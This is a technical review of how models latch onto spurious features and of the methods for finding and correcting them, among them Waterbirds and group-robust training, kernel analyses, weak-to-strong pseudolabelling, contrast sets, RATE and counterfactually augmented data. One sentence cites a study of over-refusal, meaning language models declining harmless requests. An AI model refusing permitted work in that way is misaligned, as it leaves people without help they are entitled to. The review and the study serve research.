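# Counterfactual data, invariance training and group-robust objectives for correcting what a model treats as alike

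## What it means for a model to treat inputs as alike

Supervised learning fits a model to labelled examples so that it can label new inputs, but the examples do not fully determine which new inputs should get the same label. A photograph of a gull over the sea resembles other photographs of gulls and also other photographs of the sea, and a model trained to label it "waterbird" may apply that label to new photographs based on either resemblance. If most waterbirds in the training data appear over water, both give nearly the same accuracy on that data, and the difference appears only when the model is given a photograph such as a gull in a forest.

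Several types of training methods try to correct a model that treats inputs as alike because of the wrong features. Counterfactual data augmentation adds examples edited to differ in a single property. Consistency training penalizes the model when its output changes between versions of an input that should get the same answer. Invariant risk minimization looks for relations between features and labels that hold under all the conditions in which the data arose. Group-robust objectives give more weight to the kinds of examples on which the model does worst. Other penalties apply directly to features that someone has marked as irrelevant. These methods require different knowledge from whoever supervises the training, and the hardest case is when the supervisor cannot say which features should not matter.

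An intended feature is a property of the input that should decide the label. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but should not decide it, and may stop predicting it later. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that recognized pneumonia in chest X-rays by relying on metal tokens in the scans from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease.

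### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset often used in later work. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is the kind of bird, waterbird or landbird. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background and 5% on the other. The kind of bird is the intended feature, and the background is the spurious one.

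A group consists of the examples that share a label and a value of a spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four:

| Training photographs | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The four counts come from *ExMap* (2024). They agree with the original paper, in which Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 images in total and 56 in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. In each row, 95.0% of the images have the matching background.

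Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the pooled training data. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds this way, the network classified every group in the training set perfectly. On test photographs, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the group where it did worst, called worst-group accuracy, was 60.0%.

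The failure barely shows in the average because the paper weights each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so a 40% error rate on them would lower the average by less than half a point.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data whose feature-label relations differ from those in training. The raw Waterbirds test set is an example, since half the birds of each type appear on each background. If only the proportions of the four groups change, OOD accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below the lowest of them. It can fall below that if the images have a new kind of background, such as a car park.

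An environment is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, and methods that use environments assume that spurious relations vary between them. The Waterbirds dataset is not divided into environments. If one photographer had matched bird and background in 95% of pictures and another in 80%, their two collections would be environments. Each would contain all four groups in different proportions, and someone training a model could tell the collections apart without knowing the background of any picture.

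### One gradient step

Accuracy by group shows that a model has extended labels wrongly. To see how it comes about, one can look at what a single training step does to inputs that were not part of it. Learned similarity is the degree to which training on one input changes a model's prediction on another. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, make this exact for a network f with parameters θ. Suppose a small parameter update moves the output at x by ε. To first order the output at x′ then moves by ε times

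k(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) / ‖∇f(x)‖²,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. If k is near 1, the network cannot easily change its answer on x without changing its answer on x′ by as much.

For a linear classifier, the output, or logit, is w·x and its gradient with respect to w is x, so the similarity between two inputs reduces to their dot product, x·x′. We can represent each Waterbirds photograph as (b, 2s), where b is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and s is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The factor of two represents the background being easier to pick up than the bird. The dot product of two photographs is then bb′ + 4ss′.

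Consider a logistic regression classifier in which a positive logit means "waterbird". With zero weights, it gives both classes equal probability, and the slope of the loss with respect to the logit has magnitude one half. One training step on a waterbird on water, x = (1, 2), with learning rate 0.2 therefore changes the weights to 0.2 × ½ × (1, 2) = (0.1, 0.2).

| Photograph x′ | Dot product with x | Logit after the step |
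|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 5 | +0.5 |
| Landbird on water | 3 | +0.3 |
| Waterbird on land | −3 | −0.3 |
| Landbird on land | −5 | −0.5 |

The label was correct, and the training step reduced the loss on the example it was computed from. But the step also raised the model's "waterbird" score for a landbird on water and lowered it for a waterbird on land.

A step averaged over all 4,795 training photographs has much the same effect. It moves the weights in the direction (1, 1.8). The 240 photographs with mismatched backgrounds slightly reduce the background's influence, but it is still much the larger of the two. The classifier now gets those 240 photographs wrong and the other 4,555 right, so its average accuracy is 95% and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

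This toy model recovers with more training steps. Species separates the two classes perfectly, so the loss can approach zero only if the weights also fit the 240 exceptions, and they eventually do. Real networks can behave differently. ResNet-50 also fitted its exceptions but still failed on new photographs of the same kind.

Part of the reason is nonlinearity. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). The paper raises availability by scaling a feature up, as the factor of two does above. On synthetic data with two such features, linear models were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to make a network over-rely on the more available feature, and deeper networks did so more. In images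 containing a circle and a square, a ResNet-18 favoured the shape with the larger pixel area even when its colour predicted the label less well. The same effect may apply to bird images, where the background usually covers more pixels than the bird.

Variation within groups also matters. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) study the neural tangent kernel, which is the dot product of a model's gradients at two inputs. If this kernel stays fixed and the loss is squared error, the training error splits into components, and the component with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is time. In the toy Waterbirds code, the two eigenvalues are about 4.84 and 0.16. The component with the larger eigenvalue shrinks about thirty times faster and lies mostly along the background, so the classifier learns the background first and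 corrects that reliance late. Lim, Kim and Moon find the same order in small convolutional networks trained on the actual images, where the components with large eigenvalues respond to the background.

The paper's second result gives the weights at the end of training for a linear network fitted by squared error to clustered data. When the cluster centres are perpendicular and of length 1, the final weight on a cluster's direction has size π/(σ² + π), where π is the cluster's share of the examples and σ² is the variance within clusters. If two common clusters each have 47.5% of the data and two rare ones each have 2.5%, rarity hardly matters when there is almost no variance (σ² = 0.001), because the weights are 0.998 for the common clusters and 0.962 for the rare ones. With σ² = 1 they are 0.32 and 0.024, a ratio of thirteen. The toy classifier recovered because all its waterbirds on land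 were identical. Real photographs differ from one another, so fitting 56 of them constrains the prediction for the next one much less. The formula holds for linear networks with this loss, though the paper's experiments point the same way for ResNet-18.

The same analysis applies to language models, though less precisely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses it to study over-refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmless requests. After a training step on prompt x, the change in log-probabilities at prompt x′ is, to first order, a product of three matrices: one for the error on x, one for the kernel between x and x′, and one that converts logits into log-probabilities at x′. The paper analyzes only the first token of the response because each later token depends on those before it.

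Two results suggest that this similarity changes little while a model trains. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the kernel term stays relatively stable on handwritten digits, and *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) finds that a language model's kernel during fine-tuning has a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its kernel at the start. If this holds widely, fine-tuning mostly keeps the similarity that pretraining produced. However, a cosine taken over the whole kernel could stay near 1 even if the entries for a few rare pairs changed a good deal, and those pairs are the ones that matter here.

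### When the supervisor labels only some inputs

So far every photograph had a correct label, but labels can also come from a weak supervisor, which is a person or model whose labels are less reliable than the trained model's could become. A pseudolabel is a label from a weak supervisor that the trainer uses as if it were true. A weak supervisor may leave many inputs unlabelled, and the model in training, called the student, then has to infer the missing labels from similar labelled inputs.

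Treating inputs as alike can help a model learn from inaccurate labels. Charpiat and colleagues trained a network to align satellite images with building maps, using training maps that were badly aligned. After three rounds of training and re-alignment, the median error had dropped from 18 pixels to 3.5. They attribute this to the network averaging the labels of inputs it treats as similar, so that independent errors cancel.

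Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, distinguish two gains of this kind. In pseudolabel correction, the student becomes more accurate than the pseudolabels it learned from. In coverage expansion, it does well on inputs that had no pseudolabel. Their example is a supervisor that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise abstains. A student given only word counts can reproduce this rule exactly by putting all its weight on those two words, in which case it learns nothing about other reviews. A second student, a linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence representation, is trained on the same pseudolabels and differs only in which reviews it treats as similar. It improves on the rule where the rule applies and performs reasonably where it does not.

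Their theory formalises this as a condition called expansion. An input is bad if its pseudolabel is wrong or missing, and good if its pseudolabel is right. Expansion requires that, within each true class, any large enough set of bad inputs has neighbours that make up a large enough share of the good inputs. If the student also gives most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours, it cannot copy the supervisor's mistakes without also getting many good inputs wrong, so fitting the pseudolabels pushes it towards the correct labels.

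The outcome then depends on which inputs are neighbours. Suppose a supervisor correctly labels the 4,555 Waterbirds photographs whose backgrounds match the species and leaves the other 240 unlabelled. In the toy code, each labelled photograph pushes the weights in the direction (1, 2), so the weights stay proportional to (1, 2) however long training runs. The loss on the labelled photographs approaches zero, while the classifier mislabels all 240 unlabelled ones with growing confidence. More training corrected the classifier earlier because the exceptions had labels, but here nothing in the labelled data separates species from background.

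A supervisor that labels every image, but by background, does similar damage. It mislabels only 5% of each species, but if the student's neighbourhoods also follow the background, the 56 waterbirds on land sit among landbirds on land and have few correctly labelled waterbirds near them. Expansion then fails, and the student can fit all the mistakes without penalty. Averaging would remove the errors if they were independent of the features the student uses, but they depend on the background, which the student also uses.

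Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse a less extreme case, in which a regression student partly separates the intended feature from the spurious one and its teacher does so less well. The student's gain over the teacher depends on the minority groups' share in the labelled data that trained the teacher and in the unlabelled data that the teacher pseudolabels. When the two shares are equal, the student outperforms the teacher given enough pseudolabels. When they differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can vanish even with unlimited pseudolabels. Collecting more balanced unlabelled data for the student may therefore reduce the gain if the teacher's training data stays skewed.

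### What the supervisor has to supply

Each method in this report imposes an invariance, which requires a prediction, or the relation between a feature and the label, to stay the same under a stated change. The methods differ in how they specify that change. A counterfactual edit, a minimal change to an example that alters one chosen property, specifies it one example at a time. Invariant risk minimization uses environments, and group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of the worst group, uses group labels. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) argue that group labels for every example are often unrealistic, because people withhold sensitive information or because nobody has recognized the subgroups. Their method needs labels for only part of the data.

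*Just Train Twice* (2021) does not use group labels in training. It fits an ERM model, then trains a second model with more weight on the examples that had high loss. In place of group labels, it assumes that the first model's errors fall on the minority groups. Lokhande and colleagues warn that a first model that overfits can spoil the second. Without any such assumption, the same data can fit more than one invariance, as the 4,555 typical photographs showed.

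| Method family | What the supervisor supplies | In Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual data and consistency training | Edited pairs, and whether the edit changes the label | The same bird on another background, same label |
| Invariant risk minimization and its successors | The environment of each example | Which collection a photograph came from |
| Group DRO | The group of each training example | Species and background of every photograph |
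| Group-robust training with partial labels | The group of some training examples | Species throughout, background for some photographs |
| Penalties on irrelevant features | Marks on the features that should not matter | A mask over the background |
| Two-stage methods such as *Just Train Twice* | Nothing about groups in the training data | Species only |

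## Finding out which features a model relies on

Most methods for correcting a model require someone to say which feature is spurious, so the work starts with diagnosis. In the basic test, the tester names a feature that the model may be using, builds pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature, and compares how often the prediction changes within a pair with how often it should.

In Waterbirds the suspected feature is the background. Moving a bird to the other kind of background should change no predictions, and putting the other kind of bird on the same background should change all of them. The toy classifier described earlier does the reverse after one training step averaged over the data, because its logit is then proportional to b + 3.6s and the background term, 3.6s, always outweighs the bird term, b. The test needs both kinds of edit, because changing the background also has no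 effect on a classifier that labels every photograph "landbird".

The edit itself can change the model's prediction. For example, pasting a bird onto a new background leaves cut edges that may affect the prediction. One control is to paste the same bird onto a different background of the same kind and count the predictions that flip.

### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) works mainly with edits that should change the label. A contrast set is a handful of inputs close to one test example, called the pivot, usually with a different correct label. People who know the dataset well list the phenomena it is meant to cover, draw pivots from the test set and edit them by hand. They don't look at a model's answers while doing this, so that the set doesn't reflect one model's quirks. Because the edits are small,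 most accidental features of the pivot remain, and a model that relies on them will tend to give the same answer as it gave for the pivot.

The paper covers ten language datasets. An edit took one to three minutes for most of them and about fifteen for sentence parsing. The main score is contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every member right, including the pivot.

| Dataset and task | Original test score | Score on edited examples | Consistency |
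|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| NLVR2, sentences about pairs of images | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English, attachment of prepositional phrases | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

A flip rate can be calculated from the IMDb row because each set there has one pivot and one edit that reverses the sentiment. The model got both right in 77.8% of sets. If the pivots were about as easy as the rest of the test set, the three scores imply that it got both wrong in almost no sets. So in nearly all of the other 22% it got only one right, and must have given both versions the same sentiment.

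In the parsing example "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks". If the phrase is changed to "with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". There are only two plausible attachments, so a consistency of 17.3% means that the parser almost always chose the same one whatever followed "with". Gardner and colleagues conclude that it chose according to which of the two words generally has the stronger affinity to "with".

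Edited examples could be harder, so the researchers also tested themselves on four datasets, using examples that others had edited. Their accuracy on IMDb fell only from 94.3% to 93.9%. On Quoref, a reading dataset, their score fell by 6.8 points while the model's fell by 15.1, so difficulty may explain part of the model's drop.

Contrast sets must be written by someone who understands the task, though that person doesn't need to know which shortcut the model takes. The drawback is that a failure often doesn't identify the shortcut. Passing is weak evidence that the model takes no shortcut, because no one can write every nearby input.

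### Counterfactual invariance and the direction of cause

Edits that should not change a model's prediction are often called stress tests. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines what it means to pass them. Let Z be a property that should not influence the prediction, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had changed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, except in cases of probability zero.

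With edited pairs, one can check this directly, at least for those pairs. But some edits are hard to make, such as changing the sentiment of a whole document without changing anything else. The paper therefore derives conditions that a tester can check on ordinary data that includes Z or a proxy for it. The right condition depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

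In Waterbirds the label causes the input, since the kind of bird determines what appears in the picture. A classifier that is always right would answer "waterbird" for 85% of the training photographs with water behind the bird and 1.6% of those with land. A test that required predictions to be independent of the background would therefore reject it, even though it gives the same answer on both backgrounds for each kind of bird. The appropriate condition is that the prediction f(X) be independent of the background Z among examples with the same label. The same kind of condition applies to predicting a film's star rating from a review, where the reviewer's opinion shapes the text.

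The situation changes if the label is whether readers voted a product review helpful, because the text then influences the label. Suppose the model should ignore a review's sentiment, and that book reviews are both more positive and more generously voted on. Suppose also that half of all reviews are well written, regardless of sentiment. All the well-written reviews are labelled "helpful", and so are half of the badly written positive ones, because many of those are about books. A predictor that uses only writing quality is invariant to sentiment, and it predicts "helpful" for half the positive reviews and half the negative ones. Among reviews labelled "helpful", though, it predicts that label for two thirds of the positive ones and all of the negative ones. The overall test is the right one here, because the test within labels would reject a good predictor.

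The test within labels also applies if the association is purely spurious and comes from how the data were selected rather than from a common cause such as product type. The tester has to know how the data arose and decide that Z should not matter.

Both conditions are also weaker than invariance. If changing Z raised a model's score for half the inputs and lowered it for the other half, the distribution of predictions could stay the same. The model would then meet both conditions even though its predictions changed within individual pairs.

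Veitch and colleagues turned the conditions into training penalties for BERT, a pretrained language model, and tested them on Amazon clothing reviews. In one dataset, where the label causes the text, they added letters to the words "the" and "a" that carried information about the review score. At best, swapping these marks changed the predicted label in 1.4% of reviews with the penalty that matched the causal direction, and in 2.8% with the other penalty. Using the penalty for the wrong causal direction can also do harm. In a second task, predicting a product's category while ignoring sentiment, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it had been without any penalty.

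### Rewriting a response twice

Language models can easily write edited pairs, but they tend to change more than they were asked to. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for reward models, which learn to score a language model's responses from comparisons between them. Comparing the average scores of responses with and without some attribute is misleading if, say, negative reviews also contain more typos. Having a language model rewrite each response to change the attribute removes that problem, but the rewriter may also fix the typos.

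The RATE protocol rewrites each response to reverse the attribute, then rewrites the result to restore it. It compares the two rewrites and discards the original, because the side effects of rewriting should appear in both rewrites.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model gives a rough draft 5 points and adds 1 for a friendly tone. The rewriter also tidies the draft, which adds 2 points in total, whether it does so once or several times.

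| Original response | Score | After first rewrite | After second rewrite | Effect of friendliness, single rewrite | Effect, double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 6 | 7 (unfriendly) | 8 (friendly) | 6 − 7 = −1 | 8 − 7 = +1 |
| Unfriendly | 5 | 8 (friendly) | 7 (unfriendly) | 8 − 5 = +3 | 8 − 7 = +1 |

The single rewrite gives the wrong sign for friendly responses and triples the effect for unfriendly ones. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, the errors cancel and the average is correct. If 80% of the responses are friendly, the average is −0.2, which would suggest that the reward model slightly penalizes friendliness.

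The double rewrite gives the right answer in this example because the paper's two assumptions hold: the side effects are the same in both directions of rewriting, and their effect on the score adds to the attribute's. But a second rewrite can't remove a side effect that always accompanies the attribute. If making a response friendly also made it longer, and the extra length earned half a point, both rows would give +1.5.

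Reber and colleagues tested the protocol on a feature that should not affect the reward, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6 with typos, −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, and −5.6 after a second rewrite restored the vowel. The single-rewrite estimate is therefore −2.0 and the double-rewrite estimate is zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate grew more negative as they added typos, while RATE stayed near zero. On real reward models, RATE gave much smaller effects of length than the plain comparison of averages, so some of the "length bias" reported for such models may come from the evaluation data.

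RATE needs a named attribute that a rewriter can change without changing everything else, and examples labelled for that attribute. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. RATE's result is an average, so it can be near zero even if the attribute raises some scores and lowers others.

### Attribution maps and SpRAy

Sometimes nobody has a feature to suspect. An attribution map gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the model's output, and for an image one can display the scores as a heatmap. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, use layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

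R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) R_j,

where z_ij is neuron i's contribution to neuron j in the next layer. The scores of all the pixels then add up to the output.

They applied a version of this to a Fisher vector classifier, an image model that is not a neural network, trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. For certain horse pictures, the map centred on the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one, and apparently no one had noticed. The researchers confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag by editing the images. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". When they removed the tag, the prediction of a neural network that also scored well on horse pictures hardly changed.

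Few people will look through thousands of heatmaps, and those for images without the artefact may look sensible. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups them by similarity. It computes a map for every image of interest, shrinks the maps to a common size and links each map to those most similar to it. The links form a similarity matrix S, which is used to compute the graph Laplacian L = I − D⁻¹S, where D holds each map's total similarity to the others (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*). The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each map a few coordinates, and maps with similar coordinates form a cluster. A large jump between successive eigenvalues suggests the number of clusters.

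For the horse pictures, SpRAy separated four strategies: relying on a horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. It also revealed that the neural network recognized aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make pictures square, which manual inspection had missed. For aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue. When Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the padding method, the network's output changed strongly. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the procedure to larger analyses by plotting the eigenvector coordinates in two dimensions for visual inspection.

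SpRAy doesn't require users to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand, but it does require someone who can tell whether a cluster reflects a shortcut or a legitimate strategy. Pixel-level maps show which parts of an image influenced the model's output but not which features in those parts mattered, so overlapping features, such as a colour cast and a texture, are hard to separate. Delzer and Bender suggest computing the maps at deeper layers in such cases, though they also report that SpRAy works poorly on complex features and very rare groups.

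### Whether explanations expose an unsuspected feature

The horse tag was found, but one success doesn't establish how often users would notice such a flaw. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with planted flaws in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To verify that a model relied on the artefact, they added it to images from outside that class and counted how many predictions switched to that class. They classed a model as spurious if over 85% switched, and as normal if under 10% did for every artefact.

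They then examined three types of explanation: attribution maps, TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to concepts the user names, and rankings of the training examples that most influenced a prediction. When the tester knew about the tag or stripes and looked for them, the methods could detect them. Attribution maps and TCAV did poorly on the blur even when the tester knew to look for it. None of the methods reliably exposed the flaw when the comparison used only images without the artefact, as it might if the tester didn't know to include it.

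Attribution maps also highlighted the tag when the model did not rely on it. The researchers scored how closely each map matched an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. On dog photographs containing the tag, simple gradient maps scored 0.71 for the spurious model and 0.76 for the normal one. A map that highlights a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it, so checking by editing is essential.

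The evidence is less clear for hand X-rays without the tag. Three of the four attribution methods produced maps for the two models with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's own scale. The maps therefore did differ, but a user normally has only one model and no clean copy to compare its map with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from spurious and non-spurious models. Its more favourable conclusion is that some of these explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations.

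Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some received a warning about possible spurious signals and others did not. These are the median ratings for the spurious model:

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
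|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Concept sensitivity (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered people's rating of the model by a point but did not lead them to reject it. The training examples also lowered the rating of the normal model. The median rating was below the midpoint only among people who had both the warning and TCAV, and TCAV tests only concepts the user has named.

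The study did not include SpRAy, which has the advantage here of processing the maps of a whole dataset. If the training images contain an artefact, some of those maps will come from images that show it. That helps with an artefact such as a tag in a corner, but a blur across the background may not form a recognizable cluster.

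## Writing counterfactual examples for a classifier

Researchers can also add edits like those in contrast sets to the training data, which they then call counterfactually augmented data. In the toy Waterbirds classifier, a training step on a waterbird on water pushes the weights in the direction (1, 2). If an editor replaces the waterbird with a landbird but keeps the water, the new example pushes them in the direction (1, −2). The two steps add up to (2, 0), so the pair raises the weight on the bird and leaves the weight on the background at zero. Here too, the editor doesn't have to know that the model relies on the background.

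### Editing reviews and inference pairs by hand

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired crowd workers to make such edits for two language tasks. For sentiment, they excluded the longest fifth of IMDb film reviews and sampled 2,500 from the rest, half positive and half negative. Two workers revised each review so that the opposite label applied, the text stayed coherent and nothing changed unnecessarily. Some replaced adjectives, put praise in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm, or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2%, and kept one per review at random. This left 2,440 pairs of original and revised reviews, 1,707 of them for training.

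The second task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The pairs came from SNLI, a large dataset for this task. Workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, then did the same with the premise, so each original pair produced four edits. Three other workers checked each label. The final training set has 1,666 original pairs and 6,664 edits.

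In pilot studies, workers needed about five minutes to revise a review and four to revise an inference sentence. The researchers paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, and spent $10,778.14 in total.

The table gives accuracy on sentiment for a Bi-LSTM, a recurrent network trained from scratch, and for the pretrained model BERT.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original reviews | Bi-LSTM, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
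|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revised | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both sets | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The Bi-LSTM trained only on the original reviews did little better than chance on the revised ones. Linear models trained on the same original reviews treated "horror" as negative and "romantic" as positive. Workers left such words in place when revising the reviews, so in the combined data each word appears about equally often with each label and no longer predicts either. BERT had much less to gain from the revised reviews, perhaps because its pretraining text did not contain the same accidental patterns.

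On natural language inference, BERT trained with the edits was 64.6% accurate on revised premises, compared with 44.6% when trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. On ordinary test pairs, its accuracy was 73.5% with the edits and 77.8% without them. Part of the change came from breaking a shortcut in SNLI, where the label can often be predicted from the hypothesis alone. A network given only hypotheses scored 60.2% after training on ordinary pairs and 44.0% after training on ordinary and edited pairs together.

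### Testing the explanation with noise

In a follow-up, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues tried to explain these gains, starting from a linear model in which a hidden common cause z affects an intended feature x₁ and a spurious feature x₂, and only x₁ affects the label. A regression on both features gives x₂ no weight if x₁ is measured exactly. When the measurement of x₁ is noisy, x₂ carries extra information about the true x₁, so the regression gives it some weight.

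If every coefficient and noise variance in the model is 1, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0 without measurement noise. With measurement noise of variance 1 on x₁, they are 0.6 and 0.2, and as that noise grows without limit, they approach 0 and 0.5. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that a network's imperfect representation of a text acts like measurement noise. Editing x₁ and the label together removes the link between the label and x₂, so the weight on x₂ falls to 0 even when x₁ is noisy.

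If the words that editors changed correspond to x₁, replacing them with random words in the training data should make a model worse on other kinds of text. Replacing the unedited words should make it better there, or at least do less harm. To test this, the researchers replaced increasing shares of each and retrained the models five times.

| Model and words replaced | Change on IMDb | Change on Yelp reviews |
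|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (SVM), all edited words | about −11 | −28.7 |
| Linear classifier (SVM), all unedited words | about −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT, all edited words | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT, all unedited words | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The linear classifier behaved as predicted. For BERT, noise in the unedited words also lowered accuracy on Yelp, so only the weaker form of the prediction held. The same comparison on inference data is harder to interpret, because the researchers kept only pairs with at least ten marked words, and in many of these the marked words outnumbered the unmarked ones. The pattern did not appear when they took the words from a network's attention or saliency scores instead of from human editors.

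The paper also repeated the tests on other review sources, using balanced test sets that, unlike the original ones, had equal numbers of positive and negative examples. In the first study, the edits had raised the accuracy of naive Bayes, a simple word-count classifier, on Amazon reviews by 15.7 points compared with the same amount of original data. On the balanced set, the gain was only 4.3 points. For BERT, the gains on the balanced sets were 3.3 points on Amazon, 2.3 on Yelp and 10.2 on Twitter.

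### When editors change only some of the intended features

A hypothesis such as "the two children are eating" can become false because the children are drinking or because there are three of them. If every editor changes the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, just as the word "horror" did. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) shows the effect of this in a linear model.

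The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, the intended features are normally distributed around yμ_r and the spurious ones around yμ_s, all with variance 1. The vectors μ_r and μ_s have length 1, so both kinds of feature are equally informative in training. A least-squares regression with unlimited data then gives the following weights:

1. Without edits, the weights are μ_r/3 on the intended features and μ_s/3 on the spurious ones. Nothing in the data separates the two.
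2. The best edit shifts the intended features by −2yμ_r, which moves the example to the other class's usual position, and flips the label. The spurious features stay where they were, so over originals and edits together they have no correlation with the label. The weights become μ_r/2 and 0.
3. Suppose the editors change only part of the intended features, with mean vector μ₁. The unedited part now has no correlation with the label either. The weights are μ₁/(1 + m) on the edited part and zero on everything else, where m = ‖μ₁‖² is the share of the intended signal that the editors changed.

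Joshi and He define a model's error as the mean squared difference between its output and that of the regression in step 2, on test data where the spurious features are pure noise. Without edits, the error is 1/6. They conclude that partial edits do worse than no edits if m is below about 0.767. But their proof omits the correlation between the edited and unedited intended features, which arises because both depend on the label. Including it makes the error after partial editing (1 − m)/(2(1 + m)) and lowers the threshold to 1/2.

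| Share of the intended signal edited (m) | Error after training on the edits | Error without edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.300 | 0.167 |
| 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.75 | 0.071 | 0.167 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.167 |

The argument therefore still holds, but with a lower threshold. Editing only a small part of what matters can produce a worse model than ordinary training, because the model loses a useful feature along with the spurious one.

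To check this on real edits, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits of Kaushik and colleagues by type. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. These are the accuracies on test edits of four types:

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Negation changed |
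|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 69.3 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 66.8 |

A model trained on insertions gained 4 points on insertions but lost 7 on word replacements and 14 on negation, though the negation test set had only 80 examples. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, perhaps because that category is broad and includes changes much like the others. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, training on word replacements helped on every other type of edit, so training on one narrow type doesn't always hurt performance on the rest.

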